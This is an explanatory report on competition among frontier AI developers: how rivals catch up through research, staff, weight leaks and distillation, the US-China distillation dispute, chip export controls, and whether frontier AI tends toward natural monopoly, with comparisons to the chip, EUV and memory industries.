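The group grew by either count, even though a company had to be fewer months behind to qualify in 2026. The frontier was moving faster, so ten points represented less than nine months of progress at the recent pace, compared with about 20 months at the pace of the older models. The eight companies in August were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI.

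Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI qualify on all four dates, and no other company has held the record. Mistral, the British company Stability AI and the Chinese start-up 01.AI were within ten points at the end of 2023. By August 2026 Mistral's best model was 20 points behind, and neither Stability AI nor 01.AI had a recent model in the table. Newcomers to the group outnumbered these three, but a place near the top is easy to lose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third at its release in February 2026 and has since fallen to 38th, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

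The August count may also be out of date. Fable 5.2's 174 points would put most of the other seven developers outside the ten-point range if they still had only their August models. Nearly all of them have released new models since, so a fair count isn't possible until those models' scores are available.

The lead has changed hands repeatedly since GPT-4, but only among American companies. China's best developers have stayed within reach, with their top model 9 points behind the record at the end of 2023, 10 at the end of 2024, 9 at the end of 2025 and 5 in August 2026. DeepSeek's R1 briefly reduced the gap to 3 points in January 2025.

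## How rivals catch up with the leader

Competitors closed OpenAI's first large lead in about a year and its later ones within months. They relied heavily on their own research, but they also learned from OpenAI and from each other. Know-how spreads from a leading company in several ways, some of which the company can block more easily than others.

### Papers, people and stolen files

The most open route is published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and anyone could then build one. But a published method may be worth more to a company with more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment comparing transformers with an older design, the LSTM. In a small training run, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer, and in a run 30 times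 larger, it needed 26 times as much. Both runs were tiny by frontier standards, so nobody knows how far the pattern extends. If it does hold at larger scales, even published research helps the richest developers most.

A company can also learn from a rival's success without knowing how the rival achieved it. In September 2024 OpenAI's first o1 models showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before it answered. Other developers then knew the approach was worth paying for, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A leader cannot keep this kind of information secret once it sells the product.

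Staff who move to a rival bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. The law forbids departing staff to take code or documents, but they will remember what worked. Nobody has a good measure of how much this movement of staff adds to the catch-up rate, σ. It probably helps American followers more than Chinese ones.

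Developers also share suppliers. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. A supplier that has learned to build good environments for one developer can use that skill for another, even if its contract forbids reselling the environments.

A rival could gain the most at once by stealing a model's weights, because the weights are a file and whoever copies the file has the model. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Stealing the weights would not, however, give a rival the staff or chips needed to build the model's successor.

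An open-weight release lets competitors legally obtain a model's weights. They can study the model, retrain it for their own purposes or use it to produce training data, which saves them the cost of developing an equally capable model themselves.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It sends the teacher many questions and adjusts the student's weights until the student gives similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The compute figure excludes the cost of training the teacher, which a competitor distilling another developer's model doesn't have to pay.

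A student model can learn far more from a teacher model's step-by-step solutions than from its final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model that initially solved under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3%, while training on step-by-step solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models raised it to 52–55%. On a harder set of problems, answers alone brought the student to 11% and full solutions to only 12–16%. The large gain on the easier problems may partly come from the student learning to set out its work properly, and a small model may be unable to learn harder reasoning.

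A rival can also use the teacher model to write exercises or mark the student model's attempts. The student then improves through its own trial and error, so it can surpass the teacher. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model 'distillation'*. That is plausible for a company that only imitates answers, but less so for one that combines distillation with good research of its own.

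### The dispute between American and Chinese developers

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at Nature that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though the web pages used in pretraining would have included some AI-written text.

A year later, Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data.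 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion. Pretraining uses trillions, so the exchanges could not have replaced it, but they could have helped a lot in the later stages of training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to transfer R1's reasoning to several smaller models. By that standard, MiniMax allegedly collected a very large number of exchanges and DeepSeek a fairly small one. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. The counts don't establish this, because they don't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the exchanges. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls against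 them.

The dispute then spread to governments. In July, after US claims that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some praised the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Days later, Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

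On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Moonshot declined to comment, according to *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* (The Straits Times). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. On 30 September OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry,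 2026).

Both sides may be right about the facts. Distillation is a standard technique, and using it on a competitor's model through false accounts breaks that competitor's terms of service.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long a leader's advantage lasts before anyone can download something similar. Epoch AI found that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight model was on average three months behind the best model of any kind, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the average gap from January to late May 2026 was four months, or 8 points.

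Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best models available. For each day of 2026 in the study, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model available at the time was not clearly better. This test was generous, because it counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated rescorings. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

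Even six months may be too low, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private ones may overstate it, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly.

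The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability directly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. It got as far as a model nearly seven months older on a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap appeared to be narrowing.

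The gap may since have widened again. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

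### Why following costs less than leading

Suppose a developer has ten ideas, each of which costs $10 million to test, and only the last one works. The developer spends $100 million to find it, but a follower that learns which idea worked spends only $10 million. The follower can also wait for chips to get cheaper, use distilled data and adopt methods that others have published in the meantime.

Researchers measure the combined effect of better methods and data by how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. Estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites several that put the decline at about 3 to 4 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. That paper used three families of Meta models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, then attributed the rest of the frontier's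 improvement to better methods and data. It left out distilled models, so its estimate excludes the effect of distillation, one of the main reasons why following the leader is cheap.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured followers' progress more directly. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the researcher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then calculated how fast that minimum fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

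Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests the method is very noisy. One critic argued that the result depended on models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily do better. According to the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, when the researcher removed Grok 3 and a similar Meta model, the weighted average fell to 44 times a year but the median stayed at 16. The researcher forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

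The differences matter a great deal to a poorer follower. The table shows what each rate would mean if it held steadily.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed to match the leader's model four months later | Wait for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 69% | 25 months |
| 6 times | 55% | 15 months |
| 16 times | 40% | 10 months |
| 60 times | 26% | 7 months |

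DeepSeek's V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 fit the third row well. V4-Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored within 0.3 points of it on the ECI. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about a seventh of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a similar score fell roughly 15-fold a year. This is only a rough check, because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

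All these estimates are for the cost of matching a level of capability that another developer has already reached. A follower that wants to go beyond that level must pay for its own failed experiments.

### What a leader can do about it

Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so a leader can protect its strongest model by keeping it from most customers. Anthropic already restricts Mythos 5.2 this way. But anyone can buy Fable 5.2, a more heavily safeguarded version, so the restriction mainly protects the skills that the safeguards block. Withholding a model altogether would protect it better, but the developer would lose the revenue from selling it.

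A leading developer can make its model harder to copy by hiding the model's reasoning. Since o1, OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of the full reasoning. *The Distillation Game* found that models trained on summaries learn less than models trained on full reasoning, but still learn something. Rivals can also try to recreate the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which produces new training data even if it differs from the original reasoning.

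Better security has had mixed results. Anthropic has built software to detect suspicious patterns, checks some customers more carefully and shares information with other developers. Resellers respond by spreading requests over many accounts and replacing any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

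If a company can't detect distillation, the threat of penalties is useless. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a company in this position that distils its own model and sells the result cheaply to compete with a rival's copy. The company gains customers who previously bought from neither firm, but some of its existing customers switch to the cheaper version, and it must pay for the extra training. It protects its market share but lowers its profit margin, so its lead brings in less money for the next model.

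### Chip export controls in December 2026

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the rules have changed repeatedly. These export controls limit a follower's own research as well as its copying. They apply to countries, so they don't stop one American company from catching up with another.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The controls have therefore been much tighter in practice than the approvals suggest.

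Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address the loophole. A week later, the department put seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Congress may go further. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Under one proposal, Chinese customers could never again buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely.

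It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China down. Anthropic argues that distillation hides their effect, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The low training compute of Chinese models could reflect a real chip shortage, but a company that can copy a leader cheaply might choose to spend less on compute anyway. Huawei's chips can also partly replace the restricted ones, at least for running models.

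### The gap between the United States and China

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2 in Epoch AI's table, 8 points behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had reached 161.3 the month before. It nearly matched the 153.4 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. By August the best Chinese model was 5 points behind the leader, or about four months at the recent pace of progress, though Fable 5.2 may have widened the gap again.

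Similar scores can hide very large differences in compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, which came out eleven weeks later. Grok 4 scored less than 3 points higher. Both compute estimates are speculative, but even a tenfold difference would be important, because a country with far more chips can serve more customers, run more experiments and adopt a new method on a larger scale.

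Evidence from actual use is more favourable to China. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Chinese models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at list prices, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices attract customers, but Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips to serve them with.

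## The rising cost of frontier models and how many developers can pay it

A developer can match an existing model cheaply, but it must pay for its own research to build a better one. If the cost of that research rises faster than the money customers spend on AI, some of today's developers will have to stop trying to build better models.

### Where the money goes

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, which stays the same however many people use the model. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each area of use. Running the model adds a small cost for every answer.

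Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before first selling shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after marketing and partners' fees.

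The training run that produces the finished model is a small part of the cost of development. Much of the money probably goes on experiments and failed attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, cites estimates that this run costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model in 2026 and will cost $1–3 billion in late 2027. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, but it is still below the $5–10 billion per run that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in April 2024 for 2025 or 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Developers rarely publish these costs, so the estimates may be too low.

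Data centres cost far more. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and after their first-quarter results they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, by the Financial Times's count.

An independent developer can rent this capacity instead of building it, but must commit to paying for years. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some run until 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Investors are helping to cover the difference. In November they bought 1.127 billion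 shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion, part of which went to existing shareholders.

### When one firm is cheapest

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than any two or more. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. The test for two firms is whether

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

however they divide Q into Q₁ and Q₂. The same must hold for three or more firms.

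Suppose that each developer spends $20 billion a year on development, whatever its size, and that the industry spends $67.5 billion a year running and selling its models. Three developers would then spend $127.5 billion. One developer serving the same customers would spend $87.5 billion, or 31% less, because it would pay for development only once. The saving would be 67% if running and selling the models cost nothing, and 5% if it cost $675 billion, ten times the assumed amount. The market passes the test for a natural monopoly in all three cases, but a monopolist could easily cancel out a 5% saving by improving its product too slowly.

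The test fails only if each extra answer becomes more expensive as a firm grows. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory. One factory is cheapest until it reaches capacity, and then a second firm may be able to build the next one for less. AI fits this example poorly, because a trained model can run in any number of data centres. A developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips, but it does not need to train the model again.

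Those chips may cost more, though. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A rival might have served the extra customers more cheaply if it had idle chips. Otherwise, it would have had to buy in the same tight market.

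### The case for a natural monopoly

Before ChatGPT was released, Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI applications may be natural monopolies, particularly if they are very expensive to develop and become more useful as more people use them. He expected the average computing cost of a query to keep falling as use grew. But he conceded that software generally costs little to develop compared with a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicated effort wastes less. That concession looks much weaker for frontier AI now that one data centre can cost $40 billion. In a later interview, summarised in *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, he acknowledged that the outcome could instead be a natural oligopoly, with room for a few firms.

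Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope. One model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer need not build a separate product for each market. They worry that AI could follow the path of the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when many firms entered and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors could charge more. The cost of developing a leading AI model is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it would grow faster than the cost.

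Their own evidence from 2024 pointed towards competition. Sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in public votes. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of producing one more unit. xAI had a model in the top three 17 months after its founding, so anyone willing to spend enough could apparently enter the market.

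That evidence has since weakened. Anthropic now charges customers several times what it pays to serve them. xAI has slipped well down the rankings despite ample computing capacity, which suggests that money gets a developer to the top more reliably than it keeps one there. Low prices were always an ambiguous sign, because they mean that several firms are competing today but leave those firms little to spend on their next models.

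Goldstein and Salib think the fixed costs are small relative to the market. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion a year for running ChatGPT and OpenAI's revenue of over $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, several developers could easily pay. But the $1 billion covers only training, and OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mainly to spending on research and growth. That may be right, but a developer has to keep paying for research to stay at the frontier.

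Their other arguments are stronger. They compare AI to a railway whose track halves in price every eight months, so a competitor can soon build the same line for much less. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for both ChatGPT and Claude. Lower-cost competitors and varied tastes limit what a leader can charge, but they don't ensure that several developers can afford to lead.

### Why a larger market may not have room for more firms

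If the cost of reaching the frontier were fixed, a growing market would support more developers. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explains why such costs may grow with the market instead. A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, called exogenous, such as the cost of the smallest factory that can produce efficiently. Firms choose others, called endogenous, such as spending on advertising or research to make their products more attractive.

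In a simple version of the exogenous case, N identical firms share a market with total sales S. Each makes S/N² before paying its sunk cost F, because extra competitors reduce both its share of sales and its profit margin. Firms enter until that profit only just covers F, so

N = √(S/F)

and a market four times as large supports twice as many firms. In the endogenous case, F rises with S. A larger market makes having the best product more profitable, so each firm spends more on quality, and its rivals must match it or lose customers. If F rises in proportion to S, the number of firms never increases, however large the market becomes.

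Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of this in data on real markets. A growing market made room for fewer extra firms where companies competed through advertising or research.

Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. A company that cannot get its money back by leaving has less reason to stop producing. AI developers may be in the same position. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion over several years, regardless of how much computing capacity it uses. It can cancel either deal only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails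 to fix the breach. Leaving the market would therefore save Anthropic much less than its current spending suggests.

### A worked example

Assume that identical developers share the industry's revenue equally and receive no outside money. Each keeps the same percentage of revenue after running and selling its models, and each must spend the same amount on development to stay at the frontier. The number that can survive is then

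margin × industry revenue ÷ development cost per developer

rounded down to a whole number.

| Industry revenue per year | Margin before development | Development cost per developer | Developers that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $135 billion | 50% | $20 billion | 3 |
| $270 billion | 50% | $40 billion | 3 |
| $270 billion | 50% | $60 billion | 2 |
| $270 billion | 50% | $70 billion | 1 |
| $135 billion | 66% | $20 billion | 4 |
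| $135 billion | 20% | $20 billion | 1 |

In the first row, the industry has $67.5 billion left for development, enough for three developers at $20 billion each. If revenue doubles and the cost triples, it has $135 billion left, enough for two at $60 billion each. With the same doubled revenue, there would be room for only one if the cost rose above $67.5 billion, about 3.4 times its starting level. A single remaining developer would have less reason to spend that much because it would have no rival to outdo, so a newcomer might be able to enter for less.

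The starting figures are plausible assumptions. Anthropic alone had a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it was spending at an annual rate of at least $12 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, excluding staff costs.

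That bill was about five times as high as a year earlier, while Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high. If the whole industry's revenue had grown as fast as Anthropic's, it could now support more frontier developers than in 2025. But some of Anthropic's growth presumably came from revenue its rivals would otherwise have earned, and its quarterly growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when the cost of the extra compute eliminated its operating profit.

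The calculation also assumes that all of the industry's revenue goes to frontier developers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which open-weight models, developed for about a thousandth of the cost, handle most routine work, and only a minority of customers pay for the best models. If frontier developers received 60% of the $135 billion, two could survive instead of three, and if they received 40%, only one could. Competition from cheap open-weight models could thus reduce the number of companies at the frontier, but a lone frontier developer with followers a few months behind would be far from dominant.

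### Whether a better model is worth the cost

Developers will keep raising their spending only if it produces better models and customers will pay for the improvement. Scaling laws, derived from experiments, predict how much a model's error in predicting text will fall as training compute increases. The error is roughly proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is a constant that OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 to be about 0.05. At that value, ten times as much compute reduces the error by only 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much.

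Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute for each answer, as Korinek explained in a 2024 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*. This weakens the advantage of size, because developers then pay part of the cost of quality each time the model is used. A developer with few customers can pay this cost per use as easily as one with many.

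Small improvements can still be worth a lot to customers, because errors compound over a long task. Many customers pay for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 even though DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is far cheaper. They may also notice when a model falls behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals', though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

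Nobody knows how long customers' willingness to pay will keep up with the cost. *Who will provide AI to the world?* (Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) argued that this uncertainty favours companies that already have money, because newcomers will hesitate to make such an expensive bet. In any case, costs cannot keep growing at their past rate for long. In his talk, Korinek extended the trend to $10 billion per model in 2026, which already looks too high, and $1 trillion by 2030. With a 50% margin, a developer would need $2 trillion of revenue to pay for a $1 trillion model.

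### Why suppliers fund several developers

Some developers can survive without covering their costs because their suppliers invest in them. In November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD were among the companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. All four sell it chips or computing capacity, and Google and Microsoft also compete with it.

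Much of this money returns to the suppliers as sales. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. A chip maker with idle capacity can invest especially cheaply. Nvidia kept 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs in 2024. At that margin, if a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chip maker's products, it gets $10 billion of shares for the $2.5 billion that the chips cost to make. It loses this advantage when chips are scarce, because it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash.

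A supplier also has reasons to keep several developers in business. If only one remained, that developer could demand lower prices for chips and data centres, or build its own. Competition between developers lowers the price of AI, which increases its use and the demand for computing. A supplier that owns shares in several developers also does not have to guess which will win.

This support could disappear quickly. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on borrowed money, and that if their lenders withdrew, it might get less capacity, get it later, or pay more for it. A general loss of confidence would hurt the independent developers most, because Google and Meta could keep paying for AI from their advertising revenue.

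Countries can also pay for development without making a profit. Even $20 billion a year is less than a tenth of either the American or the Chinese defence budget. Rising costs may exclude most smaller countries from the frontier, but are unlikely by themselves to leave only one country there. China's more immediate difficulty is getting enough advanced chips.

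## Capital-intensive industries that narrowed to one or two firms

In several industries, each generation of products has cost more than the last, and fewer firms have been able to pay for it. AI developers may now face the same pattern. Three of these industries are part of AI's supply chain: advanced chips, the machines that print them, and computer memory. A fourth makes large airliners.

### Leading-edge chips

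The paper *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* counts 25 companies with a factory using the newest generation of chipmaking technology in 2002–03. By 2014–16, only Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's TSMC had one.

The cost of a leading-edge factory had been rising by 11% a year, or 13% including the cost of developing the manufacturing process, while chip sales grew by about 5% a year. The surviving firms covered the difference by taking over the sales of firms that left. When a market goes from 25 equal firms to four, each firm's share rises from 4% to 25%, or about 14% a year over this period. Together with the growth of the market, that would let a survivor's sales rise by almost 20% a year, much faster than its costs. This can't continue for long, because the survivors run out of rivals whose customers they can take. When the study extended the trend, it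 found room for only one manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. It did not forecast this outcome, and treated the result as proof that chipmakers would have to introduce new nodes more slowly.

Many of the companies that left kept designing chips but paid foundries, which manufacture other firms' designs, to make them. AMD spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries in 2009, and IBM later paid GlobalFoundries to take over its chip factories. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018. UMC, another large foundry, also chose not to compete in them, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*.

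So the number of companies fell from 25 to three in about 16 years. Samsung, Intel and TSMC all began making 2-nanometre-class chips, the newest class, between mid-2025 and December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Intel and Samsung got products to market before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

Sales are much less even. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung's at 5.9%. These figures include older nodes and leave out the chips that Intel makes for itself, so they only roughly measure shares at the leading edge.

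### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. In 2000 four companies were working on machines that would use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print finer patterns: Nikon and Canon of Japan, ASML of the Netherlands, and SVG of the United States. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum and extremely smooth mirrors. It makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin every second.

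Solving these problems took far longer than planned. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that manufacturers quoted $15–20 million per machine in 2001. The first pre-production machine cost $120 million in 2010, and the price had reached about $350 million by 2023. *How ASML took over the world* (Hacker) cites an estimate that the industry had spent over $20 billion on EUV by 2014.

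ASML bought SVG in 2001, Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon stopped in 2011. Hacker dates Nikon's retreat to 2013, when its annual report mentioned EUV for the last time. Four companies became one in 11 to 13 years. ASML now sells every EUV machine and has about 90% of the whole lithography market.

Cost was only part of the reason. American government laboratories did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, funded by a group of companies led by Intel. MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* (2024) recounts that the US government refused to let Canon and Nikon take part but admitted ASML. The former head of the group later wrote that keeping the Japanese companies out had prevented strong competition in EUV.

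ASML also had more money coming in. In the early 2000s Nikon tried to improve the previous generation of machines by using light with a shorter wavelength, which required lenses made of a brittle crystal. ASML kept the old wavelength and put water between the lens and the wafer. That worked so well that ASML had two-thirds of the lithography market by 2010, and its profits helped pay for EUV.

### Memory chips

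In the mid-1990s, about twenty companies made DRAM, the main working memory of computers. As with other chips, each generation needed a more expensive factory. But DRAM follows common standards, so buyers can replace one maker's chips with another's, and in a glut the price can fall below the cost of production. A company that runs out of money during a glut can't pay for the next generation's factory.

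Intel, which sold the first successful DRAM chip, left the DRAM business in 1985 under pressure from Japanese competitors. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998. Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in 2009, and Elpida, the last big Japanese maker, went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought Elpida the following year, which left three large producers.

Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures in the Taiwanese news report *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (UDN). Three smaller Taiwanese makers had about 3% in total. Most of the remaining share, roughly 10%, probably went to CXMT, a state-backed Chinese company founded only in 2016. Demand from AI data centres has made memory scarce and expensive, which helps smaller producers too. Revenue at Nanya, one of the Taiwanese makers, rose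 by 60% that quarter as it sold older types of chip that the big three no longer make enough of.

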